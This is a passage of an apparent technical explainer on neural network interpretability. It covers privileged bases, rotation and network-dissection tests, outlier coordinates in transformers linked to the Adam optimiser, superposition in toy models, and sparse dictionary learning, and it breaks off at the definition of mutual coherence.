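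In a network that classified handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those that most strongly activated one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The results were similar in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. Random directions looked as meaningful as single units, so Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lay in the space as a whole.

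Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels applied to individual pixels. A unit in a convolutional layer has a value at every location in an image, so they could mark the regions where each unit was in the top 0.5% of its range. They then compared the marked region $M$ with the region $L$ that contained a given concept:

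$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|},$$

with both areas added up over the whole dataset. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. The score for a layer was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

Zhou and colleagues applied the test to the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. After a random rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. If typical directions were as interpretable as the axes, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many. Smaller rotations reduced the number of unique detectors by less, and the full rotation also reduced it in two other trained AlexNets.

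The rotation removed no information. Zhou and colleagues also froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5 and retrained the layers above, with and without a rotation. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. So the later layers can use the rotated vectors almost as well as the original ones, even though far fewer of the rotated coordinates match a concept.

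The two tests give different results partly because they use different inputs. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a few extreme images and accepted any property that an observer could see in them. Zhou and colleagues scored each unit over the whole dataset, so a unit scored lower if it missed a concept or fired elsewhere. For example, they found a direction in the rotated layer whose top images looked like a consistent set of heads, but it scored lower over the full dataset than the best single unit.

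A random direction in 256 dimensions typically has a weight of about 0.06 on each unit and nearly 0.2 on the unit with the largest weight. Its top images may therefore be those in which one or two heavily weighted units fire very strongly. Looking only at the top images would not reveal that, at more ordinary values, many units contribute and the common theme disappears.

The dissection test can't detect a concept that is missing from its list, and its threshold is so lenient that two regions of equal size can pass while sharing less than 8% of their area. The 80% drop is strong evidence that the axes of conv5 are more interpretable than random directions, but it doesn't show that each unit represents only one thing.

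Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test to find out whether ReLU was responsible. In a standard ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, each block's output passes through a ReLU, and rotating this output reduced the number of interpretable units. Rotation did not reduce the number in a version they trained without that ReLU, and it increased the number in a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no nonlinearity at that point. These two networks had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, which left less room for a drop but cannot explain the increase in the ConvNeXt.

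Other work also suggests that the nonlinearity causes the alignment. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, found that activation vectors tend to cluster around the axes that the activation function privileges, even when these are not the standard coordinate axes. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) describes activation functions that commute with every rotation, so no neuron has a special status. Such a function can, for example, multiply the vector by a number that depends only on its length.

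Even with ReLU, networks trained from different random weights learn neurons that differ by more than order and scale. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by connecting the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. With an unrestricted linear map plus a constant between the halves, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals. Accuracy fell noticeably more if the connection could only reorder and rescale the neurons, though still by less than 10% at all but one layer. Much of the difference between two networks is therefore order and scale, but the rest involves mixtures of neurons.

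### Outlier coordinates in language models

The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity, so the argument from ReLU does not apply to it. Yet Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. This is hard to explain if features point in random directions, because each feature would then be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

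In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. They called a value an outlier if its magnitude was above 6. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had at least one outlier in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used *kurtosis*, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. For one activation vector $h$ whose $d$ coordinates have the average $\bar h$, it is

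$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2\right)^2}.$$

If half the coordinates are 1 and half are −1, the kurtosis is 1. If one coordinate out of 1,280 is large and the rest are zero, the kurtosis is close to 1,280.

If the axes are not special, the kurtosis should be about 3, the value for a Gaussian. Suppose each feature points in a random direction, generated by drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then scaling the vector to length one. An activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, so the activation vector's coordinates should look like many draws from a single Gaussian.

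For a Gaussian variable $z$ with mean 0 and variance 1, integration by parts gives $E[z f(z)] = E[f'(z)]$ for any well-behaved function $f$. Setting $f(z) = z^3$ gives

$$E[z^4] = 3\,E[z^2] = 3,$$

and dividing by $(E[z^2])^2 = 1$ leaves 3.

A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. If the strengths of the features have a Gaussian distribution, features lying exactly along the axes would also give 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah thought a Gaussian distribution unlikely because they expected most features to be absent from most inputs.

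The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. Applying a random rotation to the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3. The extreme values therefore depended on the axes in which the model was stored.

They first suspected LayerNorm, because it depends slightly on the axes. But when they trained a model with single-scale RMSNorm instead, it performed as well as the original and its kurtosis was at least as high.

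Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a very small number to a very large one loses digits, so it might help to keep large features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah randomly rotated the residual stream of the trained RMSNorm model and adjusted the weights to match. The loss rose slightly on average from about 3.02, but by much less than it differs between training runs with different random seeds.

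Precision could still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models. In these, the program applied a fixed random rotation whenever a block read from the stream and the inverse of a rotation whenever a block wrote to it. This separated the axes of the stream from the axes in which the blocks stored their weights. One model used the same rotation everywhere, while the other used a different one for every read and write. Both trained as well as the ordinary model, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3.

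In the model with one shared rotation, the outliers had moved to the axes of the stored weights. Measured in those axes just before the MLP blocks, they were as pronounced as in the ordinary model. In the model with many rotations, they were slight even when measured this way. The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weights and become large only when all the blocks use the same axes.

These results fit the rotation argument, which predicts that the trained model computes the same function in any axes. Transformers also train well without a common set of axes. But the argument does not imply that training spreads activations evenly over all directions, and in the ordinary model they were not evenly spread. Something in training favoured the axes in which the weights are stored. After ruling out other candidates, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected the Adam optimiser, but they said they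 had not proved it.

### How Adam favours the axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. It then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. On the first step, this moves every weight by about the same amount, however large its gradient is.

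Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Ignoring the step size and the minus sign, gradient descent moves by (3, 4), while Adam's first step is (1, 1). In the rotated axes of the film-review example, the gradient is (5, 0). Gradient descent moves by (5, 0), which is its original step rotated. Adam moves by (1, 0), but its original step rotated would be (1.4, −0.2). Adam's steps differ because it rescales each coordinate separately.

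Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested whether this causes the outliers. They trained 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, varying the optimiser and parts of the architecture. One optimiser was their own OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam keeps Adam's separate step sizes but doesn't tie them to the axes of the weights.

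Most of the models also had a modified attention function that allows attention weights to add up to less than 1. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, an attention head has to put its weight somewhere, usually on the first token.

| Optimiser | Normalisation | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one scale | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
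| RMSProp | RMSNorm, one scale | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | RMSNorm, one scale | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | RMSNorm, one scale | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one scale | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one scale | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one scale per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
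| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The first five rows strongly support the suspicion about Adam. RMSProp also divides each coordinate separately, and it also produces outliers. Gradient descent nearly eliminates them, but it needed eight times as many training steps. OrthoAdam allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same number of steps as Adam and reached nearly the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and modified attention together reduced the average kurtosis after the first token from 351.9 to 3.0, with no loss of performance.

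The last three rows show that Adam is not the only cause of privileged axes. Giving each coordinate its own scale treats the axes differently from other directions during training, even though the next matrix can absorb the scales afterwards. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that a frozen output matrix could also privilege the axes, because it cannot absorb a rotation. Attention seems to matter too. In a small model with the Llama 2 architecture, the kurtosis after the first token was 170.0 with Adam, 169.5 with OrthoAdam alone, and 6.9 with both OrthoAdam and the modified attention function.

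He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, likewise concluded that extreme outliers come from a combination of optimiser and architecture. They averaged each coordinate's squared activation over many inputs, then calculated a version of kurtosis that is 1 when all coordinates are equally active. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, training with a variant of Adam gave 61.4. SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes that it learns during training, gave 5.1. Removing the normalisation layers and stabilising training in other ways also lowered the value, to 12.0 with the Adam variant and 1.2 with SOAP.

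Singh tested nine optimisers on a simpler symmetry. If a model uses two matrices $U$ and $V$ only through their product $UV^\top$, replacing them with $UQ$ and $VQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation, doesn't change the model's output, just as in a linear autoencoder. An optimiser preserves this symmetry if rotating the initial matrices by $Q$ rotates the trained matrices by the same $Q$.

If the coordinates are rotated, gradient descent's updates rotate in the same way. This is also true of Muon and Shampoo, two newer optimisers that treat each gradient as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It is not true of Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor or a method that uses only the signs of the gradients. Adam's updates still change to match if the coordinates are only reordered or have their signs flipped, because reordering only reorders the squared gradients and flipping signs leaves them unchanged.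 When Singh replaced Adam's separate averages of squared gradients with one average shared by all the weights, its updates changed to match every rotation.

The same symmetry exists inside an attention head, because its scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation of their query and key matrices. After one step of Adam, the outputs in each pair differed by about 10,000 times as much as a tiny random change to the weights could explain. By the end of training with Adam, the products of the query and key matrices differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the pairs differed no more than expected from rounding errors.

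This experiment concerns the axes inside an attention head, not those of the residual stream. It shows that Adam's result depends on the axes, but not that features line up with them. The evidence for outliers along the axes comes from the kurtosis experiments.

Changing the optimiser late in training may have little effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon for fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two and about equal on the other two. The differences may have been small because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has a pattern of activations.

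### Privileged axes and interpretable axes

An axis is privileged if the architecture or training treats it differently from other directions, whether or not a person can interpret it. The outlier coordinates, for example, are privileged but hard to interpret.

Models can use outlier coordinates even if, as Kaul and colleagues suspected, the outliers are an artefact of the optimiser with no meaning of their own. They suspected this because the same coordinates were extreme whatever the input. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) searched the last layers of eight models for coordinates whose typical value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. They found at most a few dozen per model, out of thousands.

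In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outlier coordinates to zero reduced next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing 36 random coordinates had almost no effect. Keeping only the outliers reduced the number of different tokens the model predicted from about 7,500 to 195, and its most common predictions were "the" and "a". Together, the outliers push the model towards frequent words, but the other coordinates can outweigh them when a rarer word fits better.

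Most of the other models behaved similarly, but in OPT-13B the effects of the four outlier coordinates nearly cancelled out, and removing them reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. So we cannot tell from a coordinate's size whether the model relies on it. Even in Pythia-12B, a coordinate that is extreme on most inputs is of little use for telling inputs apart. The researchers identified its role only by removing it along with the other outliers and looking at the model's predictions.

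Units privileged by a nonlinearity vary just as much in how often they detect concepts. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to an AlexNet, which rescales each unit's activations during training. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but it had significantly fewer concept detectors. The training task also matters. An AlexNet trained to add colour to grey images had almost no units that detected colours, presumably because its input images had none.

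Interpretability also varied within a single network. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check written descriptions of AlexNet's units, the raters accepted a description for 194 of the 256 units in conv5, but for only 57 of the 96 units in the first layer. ReLU acts on all these units in the same way, so it cannot explain why some have a recognisable meaning and others do not.

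## Why is finding better axes not enough?

A rotation makes the film-review layer easy to read because the layer has only two features and their directions are perpendicular, so each feature can have its own axis. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so there aren't enough axes for each feature to have its own. Both situations produce *polysemantic* coordinates, which respond to several unrelated features, but choosing better axes fixes the problem only in the first.

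Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, separate the two cases by the dot products between feature directions, which no rotation can change. If these are all zero, the features are not in superposition, even if the coordinates look polysemantic. Features with overlapping directions are in superposition only if a single decoder can recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy.

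### How PCA and ICA choose axes

PCA chooses axes by variance. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated, as Jolliffe and Cadima explain in *Principal component analysis* (2016). Suppose positivity and formality are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. Along a direction at an angle θ to the positivity direction, the variance is

$$4\cos^2\theta + 1\sin^2\theta.$$

This is largest at θ = 0, so PCA returns the positivity direction first and the formality direction second. If both variances are 4, the sum is 4 at every angle, so PCA cannot single out one perpendicular pair of axes. PCA axes are also always perpendicular, so they cannot match two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart.

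Independent component analysis (ICA) uses more information than PCA. It assumes that each data point is $x = Az + \mu$, where the entries of $z$, called sources, are statistically independent, and the columns of the matrix $A$ are their directions. Independence is a stronger condition than lack of correlation. Suppose positivity and formality are independent and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the reviews fill a square. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the two coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. When the first coordinate reaches its maximum of about 1.41, at a corner of the square, the second must be 0. ICA can therefore reject the turned axes, while PCA cannot. ICA can also recover directions that are not perpendicular.

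ICA fails when the sources are Gaussian. Independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so its coordinates are independent on every pair of perpendicular axes. Forré (2026) notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that this is a real ambiguity, not a weakness of the proofs. If at most one source is Gaussian and $A$ is invertible, the data determine the directions up to order, scale and sign.

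*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines the standard form of ICA with a square matrix $A$, so it has exactly as many sources as dimensions. PCA cannot return more directions than dimensions either, because its directions must be perpendicular, and a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest example with equally spaced directions has three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another:

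$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

On the original axes, the first coordinate responds to all three features and the second responds to features 2 and 3. A coordinate responds to every feature except those whose directions are perpendicular to its axis. In a plane, only one line is perpendicular to a given axis, and no two of the three features lie on the same line. Every axis therefore responds to at least two features, so every coordinate is polysemantic in every basis. This includes bases with skewed axes, because a coordinate on a skewed axis is still a dot product with some fixed vector.

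Whatever axes we choose, every feature must change at least one coordinate, so if there are more features than coordinates, at least two features must share one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this pigeonhole argument for neurons. If the feature directions are in general position, many more features share each coordinate than this minimum requires. In 1,000 dimensions, at most 999 features can leave a given coordinate unchanged, so with 10,000 features, at least 9,001 change it, though most may do so only slightly.

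PCA is undetermined in the three-feature example if the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, because the variance is then the same in every direction. Standard ICA returns only two coordinates for the three features, and each coordinate must mix at least two of them. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) studies a version of ICA that allows more sources than dimensions. So independence can still be useful in superposition, but the method has to return more directions than a basis contains.

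### Interference and what a ReLU can remove

We can still try to read each feature by taking the dot product with its own direction. The directions overlap, with $w_1 \cdot w_2 = \cos 120° = -0.5$, so a feature of strength 1 also adds −0.5 to the readings for the other two. This is *interference*. A ReLU removes it completely if only one feature is active and its strength is positive, but not in general:

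| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Dot products with $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| −1, 0, 0 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

When two features are equally active, the ReLU identifies the right pair but halves their strengths. If one is much weaker than the other, the ReLU outputs zero for it. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

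The damage therefore depends on how often features are active together. If three features are each independently active on half of all inputs, two or more are active together on half of inputs, but this falls to 0.7% if each feature is active on only 5% of inputs.

An even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows why a network might accept this drawback. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so the stored number is $f_1 - f_2$. One ReLU recovers feature 1 from positive values, and another recovers feature 2 from negative values. They fail only when both features are present. If each feature is present with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as absent gives an expected squared error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05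 to 0.005. The nonlinearity is essential because a linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

### The toy-model experiment

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements by itself. Their inputs were artificial lists of $n$ feature strengths. Each strength $x_i$ was zero with probability $S$, the *sparsity*, and otherwise came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild it:

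$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2.$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, and the importance $I_i$ is the weight on that feature's error in the loss. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change the output, just as with the code of a linear autoencoder, so only their lengths and the angles between them matter.

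Without the ReLU, the network stored only the $m$ most important features, in perpendicular directions, at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network stored the two most important features when all features were always active. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon.

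To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues used an approximate loss for the linear network:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum is the error from failing to store features, and the second is the error from interference. For three equally important features at 120 degrees, the first sum is 0 and the second is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Dropping one feature and storing the other two perpendicularly gives a total error of only 1. Shortening all three directions by the best amount also reduces the total to 1, so a linear network never gains from storing the extra feature. With a ReLU and one active feature at a time, the ReLU sets the negative interference to zero, and all three features can be stored without error.

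A pentagon also has positive interference, because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31. The trained network has a slightly negative bias $b$, which pushes small readings below zero, and slightly longer directions, which make up for the lost signal.

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

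$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. For the three directions at 120 degrees, $D_i$ is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The measured values clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. Opposite pairs were the preferred arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Many of the shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes did not interfere.

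Even a privileged basis did not prevent superposition. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons, superposition again depended on sparsity. If features were active on at least half of inputs, each neuron represented one feature. If they were active on 5–8% of inputs, the network stored eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. At intermediate levels of activity, some neurons represented one feature and others represented several. This could help explain why a ReLU layer in a real network can contain both kinds of neuron.

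### Why so many directions fit

In a plane, any three unit vectors include a pair whose dot product is at least 0.5 in absolute value. A high-dimensional space can hold many more directions that are nearly perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, because if we choose axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, the dot product is the first coordinate of the other.

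Large dot products are also extremely rare. The probability that one exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ random directions there are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs above the limit is less than $N^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. If this is below 1, at least one set of $N$ directions has no such pair, which is guaranteed for

$$N \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

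With $d$ = 1,280 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, this gives about 362,000 directions, with every pair between 78 and 102 degrees apart. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the guaranteed number.

Even if each pair of features overlaps only slightly, interference from many active features can add up and make them hard to recover. If $k$ features of strength 1 are active in random directions in $d$ dimensions, the total interference on a reading is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In 1,280 dimensions, 50 active features produce interference of about 0.2, compared with a signal of 1, while 1,280 active features produce interference as large as the signal. The space can hold a huge number of features, but only if few are active at once. Shi and colleagues report a similar pattern for a single linear readout that must work for every combination of $k$ active features. The required width grows roughly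 with $k^2$ but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

### Evidence from larger networks

The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, but its only task was to copy features that were sparse by design, mostly independent, and known in advance. A language model has to predict text, and nobody has a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues thought the regular shapes might be partly a quirk of their setup.

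*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* supports that suspicion. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Words that often occur together can help to reconstruct one another, so positive interference between them is useful. "December", for example, helped to reconstruct "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning instead of spreading out as far as possible. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when training penalised large weights. The network still stored more words than it had dimensions, so superposition also occurred with realistic data, though without the regular shapes.

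The most direct measurements in language models come from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), which treats each token as a feature and examines the output matrices of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia). These matrices have one row per token, often more than 50,000, in at most a few thousand dimensions. No row had shrunk to zero, so the models had not dropped any tokens to make room for others. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, but random directions would give the same trend, so it does not show that training arranged the rows carefully. The measurements also cover only the last step of the model, where the designers give every token a row, so they do not show how many features the middle layers represent.

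Evidence that features add together is easier to find. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision transformer pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the first two activation vectors was similar to the third, and other examples, ten in total, gave similar results. But perpendicular features add in the same way, so this result cannot show that there are more features than dimensions.

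Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A poor choice of axes can cause this, and so can chance. Shi and colleagues describe small models that had enough dimensions for every feature, but in which several features happened to start on the same neuron and stayed there during training. They say nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders provide direct evidence of superposition because they find more interpretable directions than the space has dimensions. This evidence is suggestive, but researchers choose the number of latents before training, so several of the directions could be versions of one feature. Barez and colleagues still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in November 2026. To confirm it for a particular layer, researchers would have to show that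 the layer represents more distinct features than it has dimensions and that a single decoder can recover all their values.

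## How can sparsity single out particular directions?

In superposition, the feature directions outnumber the dimensions, so infinitely many weighted sums of them give the same activation vector. For example, three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero, so adding 5 to all three weights doesn't change the weighted sum. Dictionary learning chooses among these sums by looking for those that use few directions.

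### The dictionary learning problem

A *dictionary* is a matrix $D$ whose columns $w_1, \dots, w_m$, called *atoms*, are directions of length one in a space with $d$ dimensions. It is *overcomplete* if $m > d$. A *code* $z$ contains one weight for each atom, and $Dz$ is the weighted sum. Given activation vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$, dictionary learning looks for one dictionary and $N$ codes that solve

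$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^N \lVert h_i - Dz_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z_i\rVert_0 \le k \ \text{ and }\ \lVert w_j\rVert = 1.$$

The L0 norm $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights, so each activation vector may use at most $k$ atoms. This limit makes the problem hard to optimise. A common alternative drops it and adds a penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights:

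$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^N \Big(\lVert h_i - Dz_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z_i\rVert_1\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w_j\rVert = 1.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. The atoms need a fixed length. Otherwise, making them ten times longer and the weights ten times smaller would leave $Dz$ unchanged but cut the L1 penalty by 90%, without making the code any sparser.

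Olshausen and Field studied this problem in the 1990s as a model of vision, as Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) recount in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. They learned dictionaries from small patches of natural images, and the atoms roughly matched the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to.

K-SVD, a widely used algorithm from 2006, alternates between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and looks for a sparse code for each data point. Then it goes through the atoms one at a time, adjusting each atom and its weights to best fit the data points that use it. If each point could use only one atom, with a weight of 1, K-SVD would reduce to k-means clustering. Researchers later applied sparse coding to language models' representations. Klindt and colleagues list examples, including a 2012 study of word embeddings and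 a 2021 study of the transformer BERT.

### Why the cost depends on orientation

Suppose a layer has two features with perpendicular directions, and only the first is active, with strength 2. On the features' own axes, the activation vector is (2, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, it is (1.41, −1.41). The squared length is 4 in both cases, so a loss that depends only on squared length is the same for both sets of axes. But turning the axes increases the L1 norm from 2 to about 2.83 and the number of nonzero coordinates from one to two.

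Other points have a lower sparsity penalty on the rotated axes. For example, the point (1.41, 1.41) becomes (2, 0). The best orientation therefore depends on which points are common in the data.

For an isotropic Gaussian, the distribution on which ICA fails, the average L1 penalty is the same for every orientation of the axes. If each coordinate has variance 1, its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so the average L1 norm in two dimensions is 1.60 for every pair of perpendicular axes. The penalty can single out directions only if the data's distribution varies with direction.

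The table compares this case with one where each feature is active on a share of inputs, independently of the others, and has a strength of 1 or −1 when active.

| Data | Average L1 norm, features' own axes | Average L1 norm, axes turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Each feature active on 10% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Each feature active on every input | 2.00 | 1.41 |

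In the last row, the L1 penalty is lower on the wrong axes. If each feature is active with probability $p$, the average penalty is $2p$ on the features' own axes. On the turned axes, the L1 norm is $\sqrt2$ whenever at least one feature is active, so the average is $\sqrt2\,p(2-p)$. The features' own axes have the lower average if $p$ is below $2-\sqrt2$, or about 59%. No other angle gives a lower average than the better of these two.

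A low L1 penalty is not evidence of real features either, because an overcomplete dictionary can lower the penalty just by having more atoms to choose from. Isotropic Gaussian data in the plane have no special directions, but replacing two orthogonal atoms with three at 120 degrees, with positive or negative weights, lowers the average L1 norm of the codes from 1.60 to 1.38. Every rotated copy of the three-atom dictionary does equally well.

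The learned dictionary does not depend on the axes in which the model happens to be stored. If an engineer rotates the residual stream by $Q$, every activation vector $h$ becomes $Qh$, and

$$\lVert Qh - QDz\rVert = \lVert h - Dz\rVert.$$

The rotated dictionary $QD$ therefore fits the rotated vectors exactly as well as $D$ fits the original ones, with the same codes. A rotation changes an activation vector's coordinates but leaves its best sparse code unchanged.

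### When a known dictionary allows only one sparse code

Suppose for now that the dictionary $D$ is known and we want to find the code $z$ for one activation vector $h$. With more atoms than dimensions, $h = Dz$ has infinitely many solutions if it has any, so the sparsest one is useful only if it is unique.

Whether it is unique depends on the *spark* of the dictionary, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Atoms are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero, with at least one nonzero weight. Suppose two different codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same vector. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, so $z - z'$ must have at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. It cannot have more nonzero entries than the two codes have between them, so

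$$\lVert z\rVert_0 + \lVert z'\rVert_0 \ \ge\ \lVert z - z'\rVert_0 \ \ge\ \mathrm{spark}(D).$$

If a code for a vector has fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(D)/2$ nonzero weights, it is the sparsest code for that vector, because any other code must have more than $\mathrm{spark}(D)/2$.

Any two of the three atoms at 120 degrees are independent, but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active feature are unique, because 1 is less than 1.5. Codes with two active features are not, because

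$$w_1 + w_2 = -w_3.$$

When features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the code (1, 1, 0) gives the same vector as (0, 0, −1). The second code is sparser, so the search wrongly returns feature 3 with strength −1.

Requiring nonnegative weights fixes this. Every code for the vector $w_1 + w_2$ has the form $(1+t,\ 1+t,\ t)$. The requirement rules out negative $t$, and positive $t$ makes all three weights nonzero, so the sparsest code is (1, 1, 0). By the same argument, the search recovers any nonnegative code with at least one zero. For example, it recovers the strengths 1, 0.4 and 0 exactly, whereas taking dot products and applying a ReLU gives 0.8, 0 and 0. When all three features are active, the search still fails because it subtracts the smallest strength from each, so (3, 2, 1) comes out as (2, 1, 0).

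However, a nonnegative code needs two opposite atoms to represent a feature that can take negative values, as positivity could for a hostile film review.

If the atoms point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, any $d$ of them are linearly independent with probability one, so the spark is $d + 1$. In 1,280 dimensions, every code with up to 640 active features would then be unique. But this guarantee assumes exact arithmetic and no noise, and computing the spark of a given dictionary requires searching a huge number of combinations of atoms.

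### Coherence and restricted isometry

The *mutual coherence* of a dictionary is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between any two atoms:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j|.$$

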